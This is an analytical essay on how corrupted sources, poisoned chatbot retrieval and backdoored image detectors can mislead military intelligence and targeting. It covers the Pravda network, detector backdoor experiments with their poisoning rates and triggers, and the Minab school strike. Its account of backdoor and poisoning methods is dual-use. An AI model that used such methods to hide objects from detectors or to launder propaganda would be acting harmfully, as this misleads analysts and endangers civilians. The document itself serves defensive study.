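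The analyst will rarely know for certain whether a source is a plant, but even a modest suspicion matters. Suppose a genuine source would send this report 80% of the time if the brigade had moved and 20% of the time if it hadn't, while a planted one would send it regardless. With a 20% chance that the source is a plant, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 1}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1} = \frac{0.84}{0.36} \approx 2.3$$

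The probability of a move then falls from 31% to about 21%. If the planted source instead announced a move only when the brigade was staying put, the probability would be about 16%. In that case, if the chance of a plant were above 37.5%, the report would be evidence against a move and the probability would fall below the original 10%.

Intelligence services knew about the problem of corrupted sources long before they had language models. They call one form of it circular reporting, in which a claim returns to the agency that first made it and is mistaken for confirmation. For example, an agency's suspicion leaks to a newspaper, an allied service quotes the newspaper, and the first agency reads the ally's report as independent support.

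The best-known case of overcounted evidence is Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German officials refused American requests to interview him, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports based on his account, according to the presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources, of whom Curveball was the main one. The DIA had already judged another of the four a fabricator, but his claim went into the speech anyway. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

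This case resembles the bottom row of the table, where even a hundred reports should have left the odds unchanged. It was not strictly circular reporting, because the claim didn't feed back on itself. Tracing all the reports to one man would only have corrected the count of sources, and somebody would still have had to find out that he was lying.

An AI summary makes it harder to count independent sources because it can merge several pages into one sentence and drop the details that would show their common origin. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes how Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, launders a story. A fake witness makes a claim in a video, obscure blogs and Telegram channels repeat it in several languages, and a careless Western outlet publishes it without mentioning its origin. A chatbot that draws on all of these may make the claim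 look widely corroborated.

Checking the chatbot against another reference may not help either. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found links to the network on Wikipedia, in chatbot answers and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and their software may both reason from the same corrupted base. Their agreement would then add almost no evidence that the report is correct.

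### The Pravda network

Pravda, a network of about 150 websites in dozens of languages, is the most closely studied example of an apparent attempt to influence what chatbots retrieve. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes the network as a laundering machine. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, with the main English-language site averaging 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard infers that the intended audience is search engines and web crawlers.

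NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly in "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

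| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 (15 claims, three versions of each) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Supporting the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The failure rates differ partly because the studies defined failure differently. NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated a claim but urged caution as a failure, while Alyukov and colleagues checked whether the answer supported the claim. The prompts also differed. A third of NewsGuard's were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases by evading its safety rules. Those prompts are a fair test of a chatbot's safeguards but a poor guide to what an honest analyst would see. Alyukov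 and colleagues included three broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and their 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times. With so few subjects, replacing one or two could have changed the 5% figure a good deal.

The two studies are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network, at 12% and 8%. Even a link doesn't prove that the network caused an answer, because the chatbot may have found the same claim in the state media that Pravda copied. Alyukov and colleagues found only four answers, about 1%, that used the network's pages to support a false claim.

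Alyukov and colleagues' evidence for data voids is that all 34 links came from narrow prompts. Fourteen followed NewsGuard's specific questions, and 20 followed questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Broad, well-covered claims produced none. This suggests that scarce information was the immediate cause, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because an adversary can target a void or create one. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids may be artificial.

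A commercial case in the Cipher Brief article shows how easily planted sources can mislead chatbots. For a Chinese state television investigation, researchers used a marketing tool to fill the web with reviews of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. There were no genuine reviews to contradict the fake ones, and within hours chatbots were recommending the product. Tools of this kind cost roughly $520 to $4,765 for three months. The article also reports that documents leaked from a sanctioned Moscow firm, which Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026, describe a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. The plan targets thinly covered subjects as well as famous ones, though its existence is not evidence that it succeeded.

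Later audits fit the idea that coverage matters most. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked them about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a larger, automated study, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When they give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time.

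By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% and 71% of their answers respectively, with 128 answers from each. "Contested" is a looser standard than "false", and a test limited to such subjects can't show how often people encounter them. Still, the results differ so much from NPR's that a chatbot's average failure rate means little without a description of the questions.

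### Vetted libraries and open sources

The low average rates for public chatbots are weak reassurance for intelligence analysis. Alyukov and colleagues tell ordinary users that trouble requires both a highly specific question on a poorly covered topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions. Few journalists will have written about one brigade's garrison, for example, and the adversary may control access to the area.

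Agencies do have protection that the public lacks. A library limited to reports from known collectors excludes planted comments and fake news sites, and each report should come with a record of its source. Most of the experiments above would fail at the first step because the attacker couldn't get a text into the library. Zou and colleagues suggest that an insider could add texts to a private collection. An attacker could also deceive a legitimate source. Vetting can establish who supplied a report more reliably than it can establish whether the report is true. Curveball's account, for example, entered American files through official channels.

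A library may also take in allied reports, press summaries and text that an assistant wrote earlier. If the assistant's answer on Monday goes into the library as a report, the assistant can use it as a source on Tuesday. That would be circular reporting within a single organisation, and the second answer might look better supported than the first.

One recent failure suggests that vetted and public material can mix easily. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that a report circulating in the US military during the war with Iran falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related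 to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and nothing in it suggests that anybody planted a document. This case of corrupted output shows how a conclusion can come to look like a finished intelligence product without any additional evidence. The contents of a planted document could gain credibility in the same way. In an opinion article for Breaking Defense, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, Mark Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Defense Department has encountered poisoning in its own systems.

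Open-source intelligence units, which work from public material, operate in conditions much closer to those of the chatbot audits. Their exposure to hostile-state sources depends heavily on the language they work in. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise as the vote approached, which suggests it was due more to how the assistants normally search than to a surge of planted material.

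A unit that studies Russia needs to read Russian state media, so an AI answer can reasonably cite it. The problem is an answer that leaves the source out. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers backed the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from. An analyst who received one of these unattributed answers would have no reason to treat it as Russian material, or to notice if it shared an origin with another report.

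Readers can't always verify an AI summary by following its links. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the linked pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

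## What happens to surveillance and reconnaissance when a detector is corrupted?

An image detector gives its users less to check than a written summary, which an analyst can compare with the documents behind it. The detector draws boxes around the objects it finds. If it draws none, usually nobody looks at the picture, because armed forces buy detectors to spare people that work. Some military video systems produce more than 400 gigabytes of data a second, according to Strom's US Marine Corps thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021).

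*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, describes a hypothetical near-future system for finding a valuable enemy asset. Cameras, radar and radio intercepts each feed an AI model, software combines the models' detections, and people review the positive ones. Any real service that is short of analysts has the same reason to check only what its models flag.

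### When one sensor directs another

A surveillance chain can save sensor time as well as analysts' time. A satellite or high-flying aircraft covers a wide area in modest detail. When a model flags a vehicle in those images, the flag directs another sensor, such as a drone camera with a narrow view, to take a closer look, which engineers call cueing. If the drone confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, a track, meaning a running record of the launcher's position and movement, is added to a shared picture that other units may use to choose targets.

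Let $p_1$ be the probability that the first detector flags a launcher, and $p_2$ the probability that the second sensor recognises it when pointed at it. If the second sensor looks only where the first has raised a flag, the chance of a confirmed track is

$$P_{\text{cued}} = p_1\,p_2$$

If both sensors search the whole area, either can start a track, and their misses are independent, the chance is

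$$P_{\text{separate}} = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The table is based on the assumptions that a second sensor recognises 95% of the launchers it looks at and that a backdoor cuts the first detector's recognition rate from 90% to 5%.

| | First detector clean | First detector backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor looks only at flags | 85.5% | 4.8% |
| Both sensors search everything | 99.5% | 95.3% |

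The second sensor works as well as before, but in the cued chain nobody points it at the launcher. Searching everything twice would fix this, but it would use up the sensor time that cueing was meant to save.

When a corrupted detector misses a launcher, it can also make analysts too confident that the area is empty. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a launcher is in a certain valley, and the detector finds nothing there. If the detector misses 10% of launchers, the chance falls to about 2%, and the analyst can reasonably send the drone elsewhere. But if the launcher would carry a trigger and the detector misses 95% of triggered launchers, the chance falls only to about 19%, and an analyst who doesn't know this will still use the 2% estimate.

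### Fifty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose an area holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. The detector finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, so it should raise about 95 flags, 45 of them on launchers. The other rows show what happens if some launchers carry a trigger that cuts their detection rate to 5%, or if an attack raises the false positive rate to 2%.

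| | Launchers found | False alarms | Flags to review | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean detector | 45 | 50 | 95 | 47% |
| 30 launchers carry the trigger | 19.5 | 50 | 69 | 28% |
| 5 launchers carry the trigger | 40.8 | 50 | 91 | 45% |
| False positive rate rises to 2% | 45 | 199 | 244 | 18% |

With 30 marked launchers, the detector's real recall is 39%, but an acceptance test on launchers without the trigger would still give 90%. Al-Sarawi, Nepal and Abbott (2022), in *Dangerous Cloaking*, also concluded from their experiments with backdoored detectors that a validation set alone will not reveal the hidden behaviour.

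Operational figures might reveal the corruption, because hiding 30 launchers removes about a quarter of the detector's flags. But the same drop would occur if about 28 launchers had left the area, and an agency watching mobile launchers expects them to leave. If the launchers carried the trigger from the start, the agency has no earlier figure to compare with. If an adversary marks only the five most important launchers, the totals change so little that ordinary variation would hide the difference.

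False alarms can do as much damage as misses if follow-up is scarce. Suppose the drone can examine 100 flags a day and takes them in random order. With the clean detector, it reaches all 45 launchers the detector found. When false alarms raise the total to 244 flags, it reaches about 18, slightly fewer than remain detected under the backdoor attack. Examining the most confident detections first might recover some of the loss. The agency would also notice the false alarms within a day and could raise the threshold or switch models. It has no reason to do either when the detector misses launchers without any sign of a fault.

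### Backdoors that researchers have planted

A detector must both locate and name an object, so a backdoor can cause several kinds of error. *ODPure* (2026) distinguishes triggers that make a detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report a "ghost" in empty space. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, includes a trigger that makes a detector miss one particular zebra in a photograph.

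*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) surveys early backdoor research on satellite images, most of which dealt with models that label a whole scene. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first backdoor designed for object detectors in aerial and satellite imagery. The attack shifts the boxes in the training labels so that the detector later puts a triggered object in the wrong place. The shifted boxes include more background, which helps the detector learn the trigger on very small objects. When one sensor's detection is used to point a second sensor, a misplaced box could be as bad as a missing one if the second sensor's view is too narrow to include the real object.

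In the most direct military test, the attack worked poorly. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 1,456 pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in them as military trucks, to make the detector call any vehicle a military truck when the patch was present. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, this worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector performed so badly overall that its owner would probably notice. It also misread clean pictures about as often as patched ones, so much of the apparent success may have come from the wrong labels rather than the patch. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such an attack is practical, though their data set is small and they tested only whether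 the detector could be made to mislabel vehicles, not whether it could be made to miss them.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained four object detectors to miss traffic signs marked with a blue square. When they altered only the training data, by deleting the labels of marked signs, one detector missed 94% of marked signs and another only 4%. When they also changed the training procedure, adding a penalty whenever the model confidently recognised a marked sign, all four detectors missed more than 90%. On photographs of real signs with real blue squares, the same detectors missed between 60% and 85%.

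An attacker who corrupts a model before its owner receives it may also need less poisoned data. In *SSL-OTA* (2024), an attack that also planted a backdoor in the pretrained part of the detector succeeded 74.8% of the time with 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

Attackers can also corrupt a radar model that several organisations train together, each keeping its own images and sharing only updates to the model. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) simulates ten such partners training on MSTAR, a public US collection of radar images of military vehicles. Malicious partners add a bright mark of three by three pixels to some of their images. With one malicious partner in ten, the shared model gave marked vehicles the attacker's label 85% of the time. When malicious partners poisoned 10% of their own images, the attack worked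 88.5% of the time with no defence and 3.2% of the time with the paper's proposed defence.

The table compares these experiments. The accuracy scores are of different kinds, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Images | What the attacker altered | Effect on marked objects | Normal score (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian vehicles | 20% of training pictures | 5–10% mislabelled | 88–92 (95) |
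| Military and civilian vehicles | 40% of training pictures | 35–52% mislabelled | 62–77 (94–95) |
| Traffic signs | Training data only | 4–94% missed | 50–56 (55–61) |
| Traffic signs | Half the training pictures, plus the training procedure | 93–98% missed | 53–57 (55–61) |
| Radar images of vehicles | Data held by one partner in ten | 85% mislabelled | 93 (about 95) |

An attacker who supplies the model or runs its training is much more effective than one who can only add images to the training data. An agency therefore has more to fear from a downloaded base model or an outside training contractor than from a few bad images, although the joint-training result shows that data alone can be enough in some settings.

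None of these experiments made a model miss a launcher in a satellite image. The radar images are cropped with the vehicle in the centre, so the model never has to search for it. The radar mark also exists only in the image file. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) calls altering pixels inside a working radar system "hardly feasible" and describes reflectors attached to the vehicle as more realistic. An attacker can, however, edit training images without time pressure. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), which also uses MSTAR, a poisoned image is barely distinguishable from the original, so checking the training images by eye would be a weak safeguard.

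A trigger may also be too small to work in satellite images. Dunnett and colleagues discarded any trigger less than four pixels across. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes xView, a public collection of satellite images in which each pixel is 30 centimetres wide on the ground. At that resolution, a four-pixel trigger would be 1.2 metres across and would fit on the roof of a launcher three metres wide. If each pixel were three metres wide, the trigger would have to be 12 metres across.

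### Why attacks are harder in the field

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an adversary could hide a valuable object from their hypothetical system by evasion alone, without altering the model. They assumed that the adversary could not edit data inside the defender's network, since anyone with that access could do more destructive things. The adversary could therefore use only paint, stickers, reflectors and altered radio signals.

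In a test on a small public image collection, an attacker with an exact copy of the classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had to guess both the model's design and its training data did almost as much damage, cutting accuracy to 18%.

The attack was much harder to carry out in the field. The researchers drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. Patches designed with full knowledge of three detectors reduced detection to almost nothing when added digitally to images. Similar patches, printed and attached to the Jeep, confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

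Zhang and colleagues also simulated corner reflectors, cheap three-sided metal objects that show up as bright spots on radar. Reflectors on the vehicles cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. They add that a cluster of bright spots attracts attention and might prompt the defender to send a camera.

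The study covers only evasion, but some of its reasoning applies to backdoors. A trigger on a vehicle also has to be visible at the sensor's resolution and from an angle the adversary can't choose. Other parts are weaker against a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack worked on 99% of video frames, the detector would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a backdoored detector misses the vehicle for the same reason in every frame, so the misses may come in long runs. Retraining also requires the defender to know that something is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues accept that attacks which cause misses are hard to notice.

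Other research, some of it newer than RAND's study, makes physical attacks look more practical, mainly at short range. Al-Sarawi and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by ordinary objects, and these kept working in 19 real videos despite changes in distance, angle and lighting. *DETOUR* (2026) proposes a trigger intended to work from several fields of view and anywhere in the picture. For radar, a Chinese review, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, reports that plain corner reflectors made a classifier misidentify a T-72 tank 12% of the time, and that changing the roughness of their surfaces raised this to 86%. That is a much stronger result than RAND's, though the classifier worked on images of single vehicles and nobody had retrained it to expect reflectors. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that patterns the ground around a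 target instead of the target itself, and tries to make the pattern less obvious to people. The Jeep's patches failed because of distance, and that remains the main reason to doubt that any of these attacks would work against a satellite.

Zhang and colleagues' other main defence is to combine different sensors, since a printed patch that fools a camera won't fool a radar. This is persuasive when each sensor has its own model and training data, but less so when one model takes in several kinds of image. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025), researchers used a matching pair of triggers to plant a backdoor in a model that reads visible and thermal images of street scenes together. They poisoned 5% of the data and could make the model mislabel one chosen object while it labelled others of the same class correctly.

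Combining sensors can also fail without an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser sensor, but its software discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, which happened at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. A surveillance system built the same way could lose track of a launcher it had already detected, and an attacker might cause this deliberately with a backdoor that kept changing the launcher's label.

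### Camouflage, decoys and poison

An adversary who wants to hide launchers has simpler options than corrupting a model. Zhang and colleagues compared a sophisticated attack on speaker-identification software with crude changes to the recording. The sophisticated attack cut accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32%. A small reduction in the sampling rate was enough to lower accuracy without a listener noticing.

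Camouflage has similar advantages. A net over a launcher can hide it from any model that analyses camera images and from people, including those who look at the raw pictures. The crew needs no access to training data, can put the net up the same day and can check how well it works with its own drone. However, a net takes time to remove and may not hide the launcher from radar.

Decoys work by wasting the defender's time. In the launcher example, if the detector flags good decoys as often as real launchers, it would take about 166 decoys to reach the same 244 flags as the attack that raised false positives. That is a lot to build, but each decoy may also fool the reviewer and perhaps the drone, while a false alarm from a poisoned model is often just a truck that a person can dismiss at a glance. However, once the defender recognises the decoys, it can use them as examples to retrain the detector.

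One clear advantage of poisoning is that the detector can miss a vehicle that looks ordinary to people. A marked launcher can drive in the open without a net, and one successful attack could hide every vehicle that carries the mark. This is most useful against a force that processes far more imagery than its people can look at, and of little use if someone looks at the images anyway.

The great disadvantage of poisoning is that the adversary can't easily check whether it worked. The attack may have to begin years before the launcher needs to hide, and the defender might since have retrained the detector, replaced it or bought a different satellite feed. A commander who trusts a backdoor that no longer exists leaves launchers in plain view. Most commanders would probably keep using camouflage nets. They would use poisoning, if at all, for a few launchers during a short period when moving quickly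 matters more than hiding from people.

### Is there any ground truth from orbit?

Satellites often watch places that the watching side cannot visit, but an agency can still get some ground truth to check whether a space-based detector has been corrupted. It can park its own vehicles at known positions on a training area and count how many the detector finds. It can also compare the detector's output with commercial satellite pictures, intercepted signals and observations from aircraft and, sometimes, people on the ground.

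These checks have gaps, and an adversary would try to exploit them. Test vehicles on a training area don't carry the trigger unless the agency already knows what it is, so the test measures ordinary recall and doesn't activate the backdoor. A commercial picture taken six hours later may show an empty clearing because the launcher has driven away. A fixed missile site is far easier to check, since many satellites can photograph it over several weeks.

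The reference lists used to measure recall can have gaps, as Cannaday and colleagues' list of Chinese missile sites once did. A site that no detector or person has found would not be on the list, so a detector's measured recall could be 100% even though it had missed a site in the open.

Commercial imagery is most useful as a check when the agency buys pictures and has its own people examine them. If it buys another company's list of detections, that list may come from a model built on the same downloaded base model, with the same backdoor. The two lists would then agree because both contain errors from the same source.

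The agency can also have people examine a random sample of the vehicles that the detector did not flag. In the example with 30 marked launchers, a sample of 1,000 unflagged vehicles would contain about three launchers on average. With a clean detector, a sample that size would contain any launchers only about 40% of the time. Finding three would be a strong reason to investigate, but people would have to examine roughly 14 times as many vehicles as the detector flagged. The check can work because the trigger affects only the model, and a person would still see a launcher in a sharp enough image. If the launcher is also under a net, people may see nothing unusual in the sample, and the agency would need radar or another sensor to find it.

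## How does a corrupted record or recommendation become a strike?

Before US forces strike a planned target, staff must identify it, decide whether hitting it serves the commander's aims, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice. A commander must then approve the strike. Each step is a chance to catch a false record, but only if somebody looks at the place itself and not just at what the database holds about it.

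### Target development in Maven Smart System

Much of this work now runs through Maven Smart System, a decision support system, which combines data and recommends actions to the person who decides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main builder is Palantir, a US data company. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was previously possible. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

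Maven puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. A moving launcher would normally enter the system this way, with a recent picture attached.

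A building is more likely to enter the target list through an old record. The official US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the database, and an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

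When staff nominate a building as a target, US doctrine requires them to review current intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept the building's classification in the database, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. A separate check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, is optional.

Maven then helps pair the target with a weapon by proposing and ranking the aircraft, ships or other units that could carry out the strike, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. This data is fresh, but it describes the attacker's own forces, so even a perfect match between a missile and a building doesn't show that the building is a barracks. The match does make the proposal look more complete.

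The estimate of civilian harm has a similar weakness, because planners' judgement of who is likely to be in and around the target depends on what they think the target is. If the database lists a school as a military store, the estimate may come out close to zero. A military lawyer then considers whether the target is lawful as described. Just Security points out that a legal review based on stale DIA data would not have exposed the error. The commander then approves or rejects the package that all these people have worked on.

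The last column below is an inference from these descriptions of the process, and practice will vary between headquarters.

| Step | What staff rely on | New evidence about the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Images, video, radar, intercepts | Yes, where a sensor is looking |
| Database entry | An earlier analyst's classification | No |
| Nomination | The entry, plus current intelligence | Yes, if staff follow doctrine |
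| Vetting (optional) | The underlying intelligence | Yes, if somebody orders it |
| Weapon pairing | The state of friendly forces | No |
| Estimate of civilian harm | The entry and lists of protected sites | Usually little |
| Legal review | The target package | No |
| Approval | The target package | No |
| Damage assessment | Images taken after the strike | Yes, but too late |

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a target list has $N$ buildings, a share $m$ of the entries wrongly describe a civilian building as military, and $k$ reviewers look at fresh evidence, each catching a share $c$ of the errors that reach them. The number of wrong entries that survive is

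$$W = N\,m\,(1-c)^k$$

Reviewers who only reread the entry don't count towards $k$. If 0.5% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, about 3.4% of entries that nobody has updated for seven years will be wrong, or 34 in a list of 1,000. If three reviewers all work from the entry, all 34 errors remain. If one of them checks a recent image and catches 70% of errors, about 10 remain, and if all three do so, about one remains. Both rates are invented, and the last figure assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, which they might not if they all used the same image.

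### What the language models do

Maven added language models after image detectors. According to CSIS, they answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, work with uploaded documents, propose courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. At the start of the war, the model was Claude, made by Anthropic, then the only leading AI company with a model in Maven's classified setting. The Pentagon and Anthropic had by then fallen out over limits on the model's use, and the government ordered agencies to stop using it within six months.

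Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both may describe the same work, since a planner can turn a point of interest into a target. In either case, a language model can't easily correct a false entry unless it also has information that contradicts it.

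Documents that users upload to Maven could contain planted falsehoods or hidden instructions. A summary of a thousand detections could also hide that they all came from one backdoored detector.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, south-eastern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, the site gained a fence, public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016, and lost its watchtowers. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017. The school had also had an online presence for years.

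The DIA's entry still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. A US official told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*) that the analyst's finding had not spread widely enough between agencies, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. According to the New York Times, the entry was neglected partly because the DIA had traditionally paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

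A second record, the Pentagon's "no-strike list" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, might have stopped the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible for updating the list, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew it was out of date. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later cut the office's staff, and the updating stopped. The target database and the no-strike list can fail together as safeguards, because both depend on someone having looked at the site recently.

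CENTCOM officers drew up coordinates from the DIA data, apparently despite some warning that it was unreliable. Cohen recounts in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, which two of the sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. This claim rests on anonymous officials, but it matters because it would make the use of stale data a decision rather than an oversight.

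It is unclear whether CENTCOM carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Planners also had more time to prepare the opening list than the pace of the strikes suggests. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the school had stood in the same place for years, and someone could have checked a recent picture before the war began.

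Teachers had started calling parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs had fallen on Tehran at about 9:40. Iranian state media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 and counts three missiles. It says the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation.

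Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's count of 156, the lowest, includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Most early accounts gave higher figures, including at least 165 in NPR's March report on Michigan Public (2026) and at least 175 in Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). CNN reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, but the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total. Airwars' range seems the most reliable because it is based on names.

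Nothing in these accounts of Minab suggests that Iran or anyone else poisoned the data by planting the false classification. The entry was accurate when it was made, but it became false when the building changed and then corrupted the output.

### Was it the AI?

People quickly suspected that AI was to blame for the strike on a school in Iran, but the first detailed accounts disputed this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed its headline claim to unnamed sources. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* pointed to outdated data and found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Officials told reporters that an error in an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the strike.

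In October, however, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's own unpublished inquiry. According to Crust News' summary of Bloomberg's report, the inquiry attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". The summary gives no details about what the AI did or what staff relied on it for.

The two accounts may not conflict, since relying too much on software is a human failing. An AI system could have contributed without misidentifying the school, by letting a small staff process so many targets that nobody had time to examine each one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A larger staff might have noticed signs of a school, such as a playground.

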